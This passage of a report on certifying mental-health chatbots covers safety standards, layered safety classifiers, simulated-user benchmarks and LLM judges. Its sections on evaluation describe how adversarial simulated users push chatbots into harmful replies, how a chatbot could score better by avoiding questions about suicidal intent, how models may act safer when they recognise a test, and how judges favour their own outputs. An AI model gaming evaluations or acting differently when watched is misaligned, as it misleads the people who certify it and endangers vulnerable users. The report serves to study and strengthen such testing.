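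IEC 63450, a standard for testing AI-enabled medical devices, is being developed. BSI's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* describes it as adding tests of the AI component to what IEC 62304 already requires. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments on the draft until 24 September. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators, says that generative AI may need additional considerations and does not aim to cover it comprehensively. For now, a certifier would have to decide which parts of the older standards to apply to a chatbot.

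### Which parts fit

*IS/ISO/TR 24971 : 2020* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' word-for-word adoption of ISO's guidance on risk management, covers random and systematic faults in separate clauses. A pump motor wears out at random, and its maker can measure how often by running a few hundred motors. A software bug is systematic because it is in every copy and causes a failure whenever the same conditions arise. Nobody has a good way to measure how often an unknown bug will cause a failure, so IEC 62304 relies on a disciplined process for keeping bugs out rather than on a measured failure rate.

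A language model is hard to classify under medical device software standards. Every copy has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), so its flaws are systematic. But its replies also depend on random draws and on wording that no engineer chose, so testers can estimate its failure rate by sampling conversations. For missed disclosures, this gives a certifier a measured estimate of P1 (the probability that a hazardous situation occurs), and makers of ordinary software can seldom offer one. The estimate only holds for the kind of conversations in the sample.

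The required paperwork fits a language model much less well. In ordinary software, a unit might be a function that looks up the crisis line for a user's country. A reviewer can read its dozen lines, and a tester can try every country. A language model consists of billions of weights, and a reviewer cannot check each one against a requirement. Manufacturers decide how finely to divide their software, so the developer could declare the whole model a single unit. It would then have to write a detailed design for that unit, which could describe the training and architecture at length without explaining why the model takes a particular remark literally.

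Most of what surrounds the model, however, is ordinary software. The crisis-line lookup, the age check, the memory store and the code that passes messages to a filter can and should all follow IEC 62304 in the usual way. Even a warm, well-judged reply fails if it gives a disconnected phone number, an error that a unit test would catch.

Many companies also rent their model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. IEC 62304 calls such a component "software of unknown provenance", meaning software that was not developed for the device or that lacks adequate development records. The manufacturer must record the component's exact version. For classes B and C, it must also state what it needs the component to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults for any that could contribute to a hazardous situation. IntuitionLabs adds in its guide to the standard that the hazard analysis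 should include the component's failure modes.

A manufacturer can design around the known faults of a database. If the supplier's list of faults shows that version 3.2 loses records when the disk is full, the manufacturer can make sure that the disk never fills up. A foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) comes with a system card instead. The card gives overall scores, but to design around the model's failures, a manufacturer needs to know which messages cause them and under what conditions. It can compile its own list of faults by testing the model, and repeat the tests with each new version, if the supplier lets it stay on a fixed version while it does so.

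### Safety cases

DCB0129, the clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health IT systems in England, is better suited to this kind of gap. It requires a manufacturer to run a risk management process, keep clinical safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. A related standard, DCB0160, puts similar duties on the hospitals and surgeries that use the system. Under one assurance scheme, set out in NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the supplier submits a plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. NHS England's Clinical Safety Group later issues an authority to release the product, so the scheme is a form of certification.

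A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the claim might be that product X, version Y, misses no more than 3% of coded hints from adults waiting for a first therapy appointment. The evidence might be a test in which it missed 6 hints out of 400. The argument must give reasons to think that the 400 hints resemble what these adults write, that the graders recognised misses correctly, and that patients get the version that the testers used. A reviewer might object that all 400 hints come from American forums, while the patients live in Leeds. The test result would still be valid, but it would not adequately support the claim until the developer also tested the product on British hints. A checklist item such as "tested for coded language" could be ticked despite this gap.

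A safety case suits language models because it lets a developer substitute other evidence for evidence it can't produce. If a checklist requires a detailed design of each software unit, the developer can only write "not applicable" or something meaningless. In a safety case, the developer can argue that a large sample of the model's behaviour serves the same purpose, and the certifier decides whether it does.

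Safety cases can also go wrong, partly because the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that its safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. NSF similarly notes that a risk file can cite a standard at every clause and still not survive serious scrutiny. A certifier could reduce this problem by paying a second team to look for flaws in the case, and by requiring every product to pass a short list of tests, however good its argument.

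DCB0129 sets out how to structure a safety case but gives little guidance on what a chatbot's safety case should contain. NHS England concedes that the current standards do not adequately address AI, and all of its focus groups named AI governance as a gap. Enforcement is also weak because health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, although newer legal powers would allow a revised version to bind both these bodies and IT suppliers. The consultation on that revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

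### Controls outside the model

If nobody can inspect the model, a developer can still put controls around it. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Sword Health, a digital health company. A small classifier reads each message together with the earlier conversation and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. It is designed to flag too many messages, and a second model, the "pass-gate", then clears figures of speech, past events without current risk, and academic questions. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the system adds instructions to the chatbot's input, for example to acknowledge what the person said and offer suitable help. When the signal is ambiguous, the system instructs the chatbot to ask first.

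Areias and colleagues tested the system on 662 conversations with simulated users, whose stories came from real online posts. Five psychologists judged the results without knowing which replies came from a chatbot with the safety layer. The safety layer raised the predicted share of conversations with a proper safety response from 63% to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Paired conversations were identical up to the first confirmed risk, so nothing said before that point can explain the gain. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, and the interval around Qwen's 88% runs from 66% to 96%.

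The system detected 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. In the earlier example of 100,000 users with 150 at risk, that would mean 138 correct flags, 12 misses and about 15,000 false alarms. The false alarm rate would probably be lower in a general-purpose chatbot, since the safe conversations in this test were also about mental health, and on a set of single prompts the system wrongly flagged only 2%. The paper also reports low rates of over-escalation, around 8% for Qwen with the safety layer. But the psychologists rated escalation only where they had seen a risk, so a certifier cannot use this figure to judge how the chatbot treats somebody who is merely sad.

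Areias and colleagues compare their design to safety-critical engineering, where important decisions rest on more than one signal. The comparison is fair for false alarms, because two models have to agree before the chatbot escalates. But the second layer can't reduce missed disclosures and may add to them, because it checks only the messages that the classifier flags and may wrongly clear some of them. If each step correctly flags 96% of the real risks that reach it, the two together flag about 92%.

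### When the layers fail together

When the safety layer misses a risk, the user gets the chatbot's own response. GPT-5-chat responded properly about 63% of the time on its own. If its failures were independent of the safety layer's misses, roughly 3% of risky conversations would get past both (8% missed by the layer × 37% handled improperly by the chatbot). With Qwen, the figure would be almost 6%, so the residual risk depends on the chatbot even though the safety layer works with any model.

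The lapses are probably related. Different models often miss the same hints, and in this study GPT-5-chat served both as the gate and as one of the two chatbots. Suppose the classifier flags the bus message, but GPT-5-chat, as the gate, reads it as being only about a bus. The same model then writes the reply and will probably make the same mistake. In the worst case, the chatbot fails in every conversation that the safety layer misses, and the combined failure rate is 8% instead of 3%. An update to the shared model could also suddenly weaken both the gate and the chatbot.

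Engineers call it common-cause failure when several safety layers fail for the same reason. A developer can reduce it by building the gate on a different model and by having clinicians read a random sample of the conversations that no layer flagged. The developer can also decide what happens when the classifier's server goes down. The cautious choice is to treat every message as flagged until the server is back, although this leads to some needless questions. A developer that multiplies its layers' failure rates in a hazard log should have to justify doing so by running the conversations that one layer missed through the next layer and counting how many it catches.

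## Making the test conversations

To count missed disclosures, testers need conversations that contain disclosures. Testing an unproven chatbot on people in crisis would be unethical, so testers usually have a second language model play the person. This simulated user works from a vignette, a scripted description of the case.

### One vignette from start to finish

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) describe one such process in *K-Bench*. They chose four risks: suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. They drew on anonymised accounts from people with experience of these problems. They combined each of the 16 possible sets of risks, including no risk, with three levels of how clearly the person thinks, and generated 300 cases for each of the 48 combinations. Each of the 14,400 cases is a table row with up to 122 entries, such as the person's age, past attempts, sources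 of support and readiness to open up. Software rejects contradictory rows, such as one that gives a suicide plan to somebody with no suicide risk.

Vowels and colleagues keep the finished vignettes secret, but one on this pattern might describe Martin, who is 52 and lost his job in the spring. He drinks most evenings. His sister drives over every Sunday, and he looks forward to it. He plans to end his life and has told nobody. The simulated user gets these facts along with instructions on when to reveal them. It should open with a complaint about sleep, mention the drinking only if the chatbot asks about his evenings, and remark around the ninth turn that his sister won't have to make that drive much longer. It should admit to the plan only if the chatbot asks directly.

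The tester then lets Martin and a chatbot talk for up to 20 turns. One chatbot offers sleep tips and, when Martin mentions his sister, says how nice it will be for her to have her Sundays back, and the plan never comes up. Another chatbot asks what he means and then whether he is thinking about suicide. Martin says yes, so it asks whether he is safe tonight and gives him a crisis line. The tester saves both transcripts, with the model version, system prompt and settings, and passes them to the graders.

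The worse chatbot could avoid a bad mark here because the example claim about crisis contacts applies once an adult "states suicidal intent", and Martin never stated any to the first chatbot. A tester who goes only by the transcript would leave that conversation out of the count, so a chatbot could improve its record by never asking about intent. A certifier can prevent this by using the vignette to decide whether the claim applies. Martin has a plan in the vignette, so every conversation with him counts, provided the simulated user gave the hint.

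### Three test sets

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an early version of Spring Health's VERA-MH against clinicians' ratings, using 10 profiles and conversations of up to 20 turns. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100 personas and allows 30 turns. SIM-VAIL, from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), pairs five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan.

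| Test set | What it covers | Simulated people | Maximum turns | Among the newest models scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, current version | Suicide | 100, with two conversations each | 30 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| SIM-VAIL | Depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder, insecure attachment | 30, with three conversations per chatbot | 10 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| K-Bench | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse | 200 | 20 | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 |

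None of these papers covers the GPT-6 models that OpenAI released in autumn 2026, although Vowels and colleagues keep adding models to a public leaderboard.

K-Bench covers the widest range of models. Vowels and colleagues scored 125 configurations of 33 models, each with a particular system prompt and reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score for handling risk, 96.11. IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro came last on both, with 81.19 and 52.39.

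Within the risk score, clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting a risk, averaged 99.8, while risk exploration averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Risk exploration covers the questions a clinician would ask next: how immediate the danger is, whether it has happened before, and what keeps the person safe.

VERA-MH's validation study found a similar gap in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of the 270 clinician ratings on each part of the rubric, only four faulted a chatbot for overlooking a possible risk, but 144 faulted it for not finding out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. The gap appears in two test sets with different vignettes and rubrics, so it is probably a real weakness of the models. For the current version of VERA-MH, Belli and colleagues publish a grid of 20 percentages per model instead of a single score, which makes products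 harder to rank but shows where each one fails.

On SIM-VAIL's scale of concerning behaviour, from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Neither is among K-Bench's four risks, so a model with a near-perfect K-Bench score might still encourage a manic user who wants to put his savings into a business he thought of last night.

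SIM-VAIL's simulated users are also adversarial. Weilnhammer and colleagues instruct them to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a failure, and to stop once they get one. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) also let software rewrite the user's approach up to five times if the chatbot does not fail. They tested eight models as the counsellor and got a reply they count as clinically significant harm in 91% to almost 100% of cases. Because these tests deliberately search for failures, the percentages do not estimate how often users come to harm. The tests are more useful for hazard analysis, because each success is a sequence of events that the manufacturer may not have thought of.

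### Single prompts and long conversations

Many safety tests avoid simulated users by sending one message and grading one reply. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 143 rely on single exchanges. Such tests cost little to run, and every model gets exactly the same input. But Martin's first message is about sleep, and a good reply to it doesn't show how the model will respond at turn nine.

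Several studies suggest that later turns are harder for models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played the clients. They paraphrased seven scripted statements, each adding a risk factor such as hopelessness or a past attempt. As the conversation went on, the model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. This is worrying because clients got the least encouragement to continue when they had disclosed the most. Risk and conversation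 length increased together, so the experiment can't show which one the model was reacting to. It also covers only one open model from 2025.

In SIM-VAIL, too, concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn. Some of that increase is expected when the simulated user keeps pushing for a failure, so a second experiment by Weilnhammer and colleagues is better evidence that a chatbot's own earlier replies can make its later ones worse. They took the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The effect is modest, but a test with only one reply cannot detect it.

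Even 20 turns can be too few. Vowels and colleagues report that some conversations ended before the chatbot reached safety planning or a referral, especially when the simulated person had several problems. They leave these steps out of the score, which avoids penalizing the chatbot for running out of turns but leaves the steps untested. All three test sets also start each conversation from scratch, so they cannot show how a chatbot treats someone who comes back every night for a month.

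### The model and the product

All three test sets accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with a model directly. API access bypasses much of the deployed configuration that a certificate has to cover, including any pop-up messages and any route to a human.

K-Bench gives some idea of how much the system prompt alone can affect results. Vowels and colleagues tested many models twice, once as "a helpful assistant" and once with a longer prompt describing a warm source of emotional support. With the supportive prompt, Granite's risk score rose by 17.9 points, while that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fell by 6.1 in one setting. The supportive prompt lowered the risk score in 37 of 61 such comparisons. One possible reason is that it told models to let risk emerge through the conversation and did not authorise them to screen for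 it. If so, a developer who writes a warmer prompt could make a product less likely to ask users about risk.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested finished products instead. Working mainly at Singapore's media and technology regulator, they held 960 conversations of 20 turns through the products' public interfaces. Their six simulated people range from teenagers to an elderly person and speak like Singaporeans, some in Singlish. Each has two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A grading model counted harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging contact with other people. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4 per conversation, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Grok 4.3 averaged 12. The companion apps, Replika and three Character.AI characters, averaged 12 to 17.4.

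GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 scored much closer together on K-Bench than in the Singapore study. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 98 to 99 overall and Grok 4.3 scored 94 to 95. The product around the model may account for the larger gap in Singapore, but the two studies also used different simulated people, rubrics and graders. Nobody has yet run the same vignettes on these models both with and without the product. A certifier could do so, and comparing the results would show whether a fault lay in the model or in what the company had built around it.

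Testing the finished product also has drawbacks, because the company may update it partway through and testers cannot control its settings. Liao and colleagues therefore call their results a snapshot. A developer that wants a certificate could solve both problems by giving the certifier a frozen copy of the whole product, including its filters and memory.

### How real the simulated people are

A chatbot's record with Martin is informative only if real people like him talk the way he does. The three test sets were checked for this in different ways, none of them conclusive.

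Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to read whole conversations and rate the simulated user from 1 to 5. The users averaged 3.4 for how they presented as people with mental health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated. The raters' main complaint was repetition. The simulated users also often departed from their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed matched the intended level only 37% of the time. Their ratings of suicide risk matched 72% of the time, and in nearly all the mismatches the user seemed less at risk than the vignette specified. A tester who relies on the vignette's risk level could therefore fault a chatbot for responding mildly to a user who seemed to be at low risk. For the K-Bench transcripts that clinicians rated, Vowels and colleagues addressed this problem by selecting conversations based on what the simulated user actually said.

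SIM-VAIL's users did better. Twenty-seven clinicians gave them an average of 4.2 out of 5 and rated only 1% of 488 exchanges as clearly artificial. But they rated single exchanges, in which repetition is harder to notice. Belli and colleagues also point out that clinicians are used to therapy sessions, whereas people are usually more direct with chatbots, so a simulated user might earn a high rating by sounding like a therapy patient rather than a typical chatbot user.

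For K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues compared simulated users' messages with those from recordings of 50 real people talking to Amanda, a mental health chatbot. They cut the messages into pieces of about 20 words, converted each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the two sets were. The two sets overlapped substantially, and they conclude that their simulated users are a realistic basis for comparing models.

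That conclusion is too strong for a test about danger. The studies of Amanda did not let people at risk continue, so all 50 real conversations, and the simulated ones compared with them, involve people who were not at risk. The match is therefore little evidence about the other 160 vignettes, which are the reason for the test. Excerpts of 20 words are also too short to show pacing. A simulated Martin could use all the right phrases and still reveal his plan ten turns before a real man would. Settling the matter would require comparing simulated conversations with real ones in which people were at risk, and companies that run chatbots hold most of those.

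Some real conversations are also odder than anything a clinician would think to script. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Schwettmann, a researcher on Transluce's study of chatbots and suicide, describes suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for a friend of hers. The fiction included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

### Full marks and leaked questions

K-Bench's clinical judgement score is close to useless for ranking models because nearly all of them do well. All but two of the 125 configurations scored above 93 overall, and the best two were 0.01 points apart. A certifier can still use the score as a minimum requirement. Risk exploration scores still differ between models, so more of the new vignettes should test it.

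High scores may also come from practice on the test itself. Anybody can download VERA-MH's code, personas and rubric. The simulated users generate new conversations on every run, so a developer can't simply memorise the answers. But Belli and colleagues acknowledge that models could still overfit to the 100 fixed personas. They add that a company could run the test several times and publish its best result. Even honest use makes a score harder to interpret, as with the improved result of Spring Health's own product. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification.

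Vowels and colleagues, by contrast, publish their methods and scores but withhold the vignettes, the disclosure schedules, the transcripts and the exact instructions to the grading model. Withholding these makes it harder to train for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a simulated victim of domestic violence is believable or a stereotype. The secrecy is also incomplete, because whenever a tester runs a vignette through a company's API, that company's servers receive the simulated user's half of the conversation.

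A certifier could get most of both benefits by publishing the method and keeping only the current batch of vignettes private. K-Bench's table has 14,400 rows and each round of testing uses 200 vignettes, so the certifier could draw a new batch for every application. It could reuse a few old vignettes to keep results comparable from year to year, and release the rest after use. Independent clinicians could inspect the current batch under a confidentiality agreement.

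A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot realised that it was part of an audit, but they could only detect this from its replies, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Early versions of VERA-MH contained clear signs of a test, as the simulated users wrote several faultless paragraphs at a time, put their moods between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Evaluators could check for this effect by sorting the transcripts by how realistic clinicians found them. If a chatbot is safer with the least convincing users than with the most convincing ones, its score probably overstates how safely it treats real people.

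### Weighting the cases

Test sets contain far more emergencies than real life does. In K-Bench, 89 of the 200 vignettes involve imminent danger, whereas OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The imbalance is deliberate and sensible, since a realistic sample of 200 conversations would probably include nobody with a suicide plan. But it means that a model's average failure rate on the test set is not the rate that users experience.

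Yu and colleagues propose a correction, which multiplies how often a model fails on a kind of request by how common that request is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

This version suits requests that a model ought to refuse, such as a request for hateful text. With people in distress a refusal can itself be the failure, so a tester would replace the first term with the measured failure rate, f. Failures also differ in severity. If n is the number of real conversations of a given kind and s is the harm done by one failure, then

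expected harm = Σ (n × f × s)

where the sum runs over all kinds of conversation. The table compares two invented products. For ordinary distress, a failure is a needless referral to crisis services, and the harm column uses that as its unit.

| Kind of conversation | Share of test set | Number in 10,000 real conversations | Product A fails | Product B fails | Harm per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
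| Ordinary distress | 20% | 9,500 | 2% | 10% | 1 |
| Coded hint of suicide | 30% | 400 | 20% | 5% | 50 |
| Stated suicide plan | 50% | 100 | 1% | 4% | 100 |

On the test set, A fails 6.9% of the time and B 5.5%, so B looks slightly better. In 10,000 real conversations, A would fail 271 times and B 974 times, mostly by sending people to services they did not need. Weighting the failures by severity puts B ahead again, with an expected harm of 2,350 against A's 4,290, because A misses 80 hints and B misses 20.

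That last result depends on the 50 in the harm column, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If a missed hint were only as bad as 17 needless referrals, A would do better. A certifier who sets separate limits for each kind of conversation doesn't need an exact figure, but can still use rough weights to decide which kinds need the strictest limits and the most test cases.

Only the developer can count the real conversations directly. Coded hints are especially hard to count because detecting them reliably is much of the problem. A tester without these counts can repeat the calculation with a low and a high guess to see whether the ranking changes.

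Yu and colleagues also apply the method to American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good reply 12.5% of the time, yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from the study's assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%. That difference in reach does not make either chatbot safer for an individual teenager. But a certifier who sets the same maximum failure rate for every product allows the most failures for the most popular one.

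## Grading the responses

Somebody has to decide whether the chatbot failed Martin in their conversation. The answer that counts as correct is called the reference standard. For a program that reads photographs of moles, it is a biopsy, but for a conversation about suicide it is usually the opinion of clinicians, who do not always agree.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The Stanford researchers found their three incompatible clinical frameworks while measuring such disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts and psychosis. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They did not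 know which model had written each reply, and they had practised using the scales together in a 90-minute session.

Agreement was poor on every factor. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies:

ICC = variance between replies / (variance between replies + variance between raters + remaining variance)

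A reliability of 1 would mean that all three psychiatrists gave each reply the same score, while a value near 0 would mean that a reply's score is almost no guide to its quality. The values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a reply sets out the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. The psychiatrists disagreed most on dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm, although their table shows slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations than about suicide.

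Interviews afterwards explain some of this. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was lenient with replies that would not. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. The third wanted replies to consider the user's culture and to state outright that they came from an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, and the third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the first had given a 4.

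Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because somebody would have to give up a defensible view of good care. One psychiatrist told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." Their doubt seems too pessimistic for the boundaries factor. A certifier could instead ask whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. All three psychiatrists would probably give the same answers. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot has to do both, but the behavioural specification can settle that once, in public, instead of leaving it to each grader.

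The study is also too small to show how much of the disagreement comes from philosophy. Only one psychiatrist represents each framework, and each rated every reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would be over time. A low ICC can also mean that the replies were similar in quality. If all 360 had been equally good, the ICC would be zero even if the psychiatrists never differed by more than a point. It is also unclear which end of the harm scales is good. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor, but they interpret the third psychiatrist's harm averages of more than 4.7 as a sign of great concern. If 5 was the best score for harm too, this psychiatrist saw the least harm of the three.

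### Why 0.77 can be better than 89%

The validation studies for VERA-MH and K-Bench found much more agreement, but they measured it in different ways.

| Study | What the graders decided | Statistic | Clinicians with one another | LLM judge with clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors | ICC | 0.087 to 0.295 | Not tested |
| VERA-MH | One of four ratings on five dimensions | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 | 0.81 |
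| K-Bench | Answers to specific rubric items | Exact agreement | 89.4% | 94.2% |

Exact agreement is the percentage of cases in which two graders give the same answer, including those in which they match by luck. Suppose two graders don't read the conversations and each pass 95% of them at random. They will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Krippendorff's alpha removes this luck. In simplified form,

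alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so the two careless graders would get about 0, while perfect agreement gives 1.

The counts Bentley and colleagues report for VERA-MH imply that pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, less than K-Bench's 89.4%. But the VERA-MH clinicians used all four available ratings fairly often, so they would agree by chance only about 28% of the time, which is why alpha is still about 0.77.

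K-Bench, by contrast, includes items that almost every chatbot passes. On clinical judgement, clinicians agreed with one another 98.2% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus every time. If 99% of the answers were passes, a judge that passed every conversation without reading it would also match the clinicians almost every time. Chance alone would produce 98% agreement between clinicians, so 98.2% would correspond to an alpha of only about 0.1.

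The harder items are more informative. In the study by Vowels and colleagues, clinicians agreed 82.1% of the time on risk exploration but 65.7% on the severity of suicide risk. The judge matched their consensus on suicide severity 77.5% of the time. Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, particularly high and imminent. The choice between those two may determine whether a chatbot should mention a helpline or urge the user to call an ambulance, so a certifier should avoid claims that depend on it.

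Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha, which allows a rough comparison with VERA-MH. They got 0.147 overall and −0.203 for boundaries, where a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. The gap between the two studies is therefore not just a result of using different statistics.

In both validation studies, the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. This could happen even if the judge were no more accurate than a single clinician, because a consensus can be more accurate than the individuals who form it. Suppose three clinicians each answer a yes-or-no item correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them will agree 82% of the time, but the majority will be right 97% of the time. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, independently of the clinicians, will agree with the majority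 88% of the time. When Bentley and colleagues added the judge to the clinicians as another rater, alpha fell only from 0.77 to 0.76, which suggests that the judge was about as consistent as another clinician would have been.

### What concrete items can settle

VERA-MH's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave a valid crisis resource, whereas Jafari's psychiatrists gave overall scores for qualities like empathy. Concrete items may produce agreement where general impressions do not, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

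K-Bench offers some support. The same clinicians answered both kinds of question about the same transcripts, and they agreed 84.5% of the time on items about identifying a risk and 75.3% of the time on its severity. Part of that gap may exist because graders agree by chance less often when they have more levels to choose from.

The studies differ in other ways too. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialities and outlooks. The six clinicians in the VERA-MH study all worked for Spring Health, trained together on the form and got feedback along the way, so they may have shared habits that outside clinicians lack. They also saw plenty of clearly bad behaviour, and almost a quarter of their ratings were "high potential for harm". None of the three studies had the same clinicians grade the same conversations once with concrete items and once with overall scores.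 A certifier could run that experiment cheaply with 50 transcripts.

Even concrete items leave room for judgement. The most common disagreement in VERA-MH, 27.5% of all disagreements, was between the best and worst ratings, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because the worst item determines the rating. Two clinicians can agree about everything except whether the user needed a crisis line and still give opposite ratings.

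Concrete items also miss much of what makes a reply good. A chatbot can ask Martin about suicide so abruptly that he denies it and leaves, and still pass the item. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that telling somebody they are doing fine may comfort them now but delay treatment for years. An item about a single conversation would not show this delay. A certifier could use yes-or-no items for the limits in the claim and ask clinicians to rate tone and fit separately. Jafari and colleagues would use disagreement on such ratings to decide which cases need closer human review.

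### A language model as the judge

K-Bench's tests produced 25,000 conversations, far too many for clinicians to read, so an LLM judge reads them instead. The judge receives the transcript, the rubric items and instructions for applying them. It answers each item, and software turns the answers into a score. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) questioned whether LLM judging is valid for tasks that need expert knowledge in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*.

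Good overall agreement can hide poor performance on the worst replies. Bentley and colleagues tried four models as judges for VERA-MH. The models caught between 77.4% and 84.9% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm, so even the best missed about one in seven.

A judge built on the same model as the chatbot may miss the same things the chatbot misses, as a safety layer can. In K-Bench, GPT-4o both plays the patient and grades the chatbot, so it may recognise hints it wrote more easily than hints from a real person.

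Judges can also favour their own replies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, first tested judges on rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. When a reply broke a rule, a judge could be over 50% more likely to miss the violation if it had written the reply. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points, and items about emergency referrals were among the most affected. GPT-5 favoured its own replies on HealthBench, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick did not, so a certifier has to measure the bias for each judge.

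Hiding a model's name does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the bias, and judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. Pombal and colleagues got better results from a panel of judges from different families, though some bias remained. K-Bench relies on a single judge from OpenAI, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, has the best overall score. That does not prove favouritism, but a second judge from another company would make the ranking easier to trust.

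The verdict also depends on the judge's instructions. A judge may pass a reply if the item says the chatbot "asked about suicide" but fail it if the item says "asked clearly and directly". Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference when the judge received items one at a time than all at once.

A new version of the judge can also change the grades. In Bentley's study, GPT-4o graded the same conversations five times with an alpha of 0.98 between runs, but its alpha with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, was only 0.78. A developer who upgrades the judge between two tests may therefore report an improvement or decline in a product that has not changed. Vowels and colleagues avoid this by keeping one frozen version of GPT-4o, which works for as long as OpenAI offers it. The alpha of 0.98 does not prove that GPT-4o's grades were accurate, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

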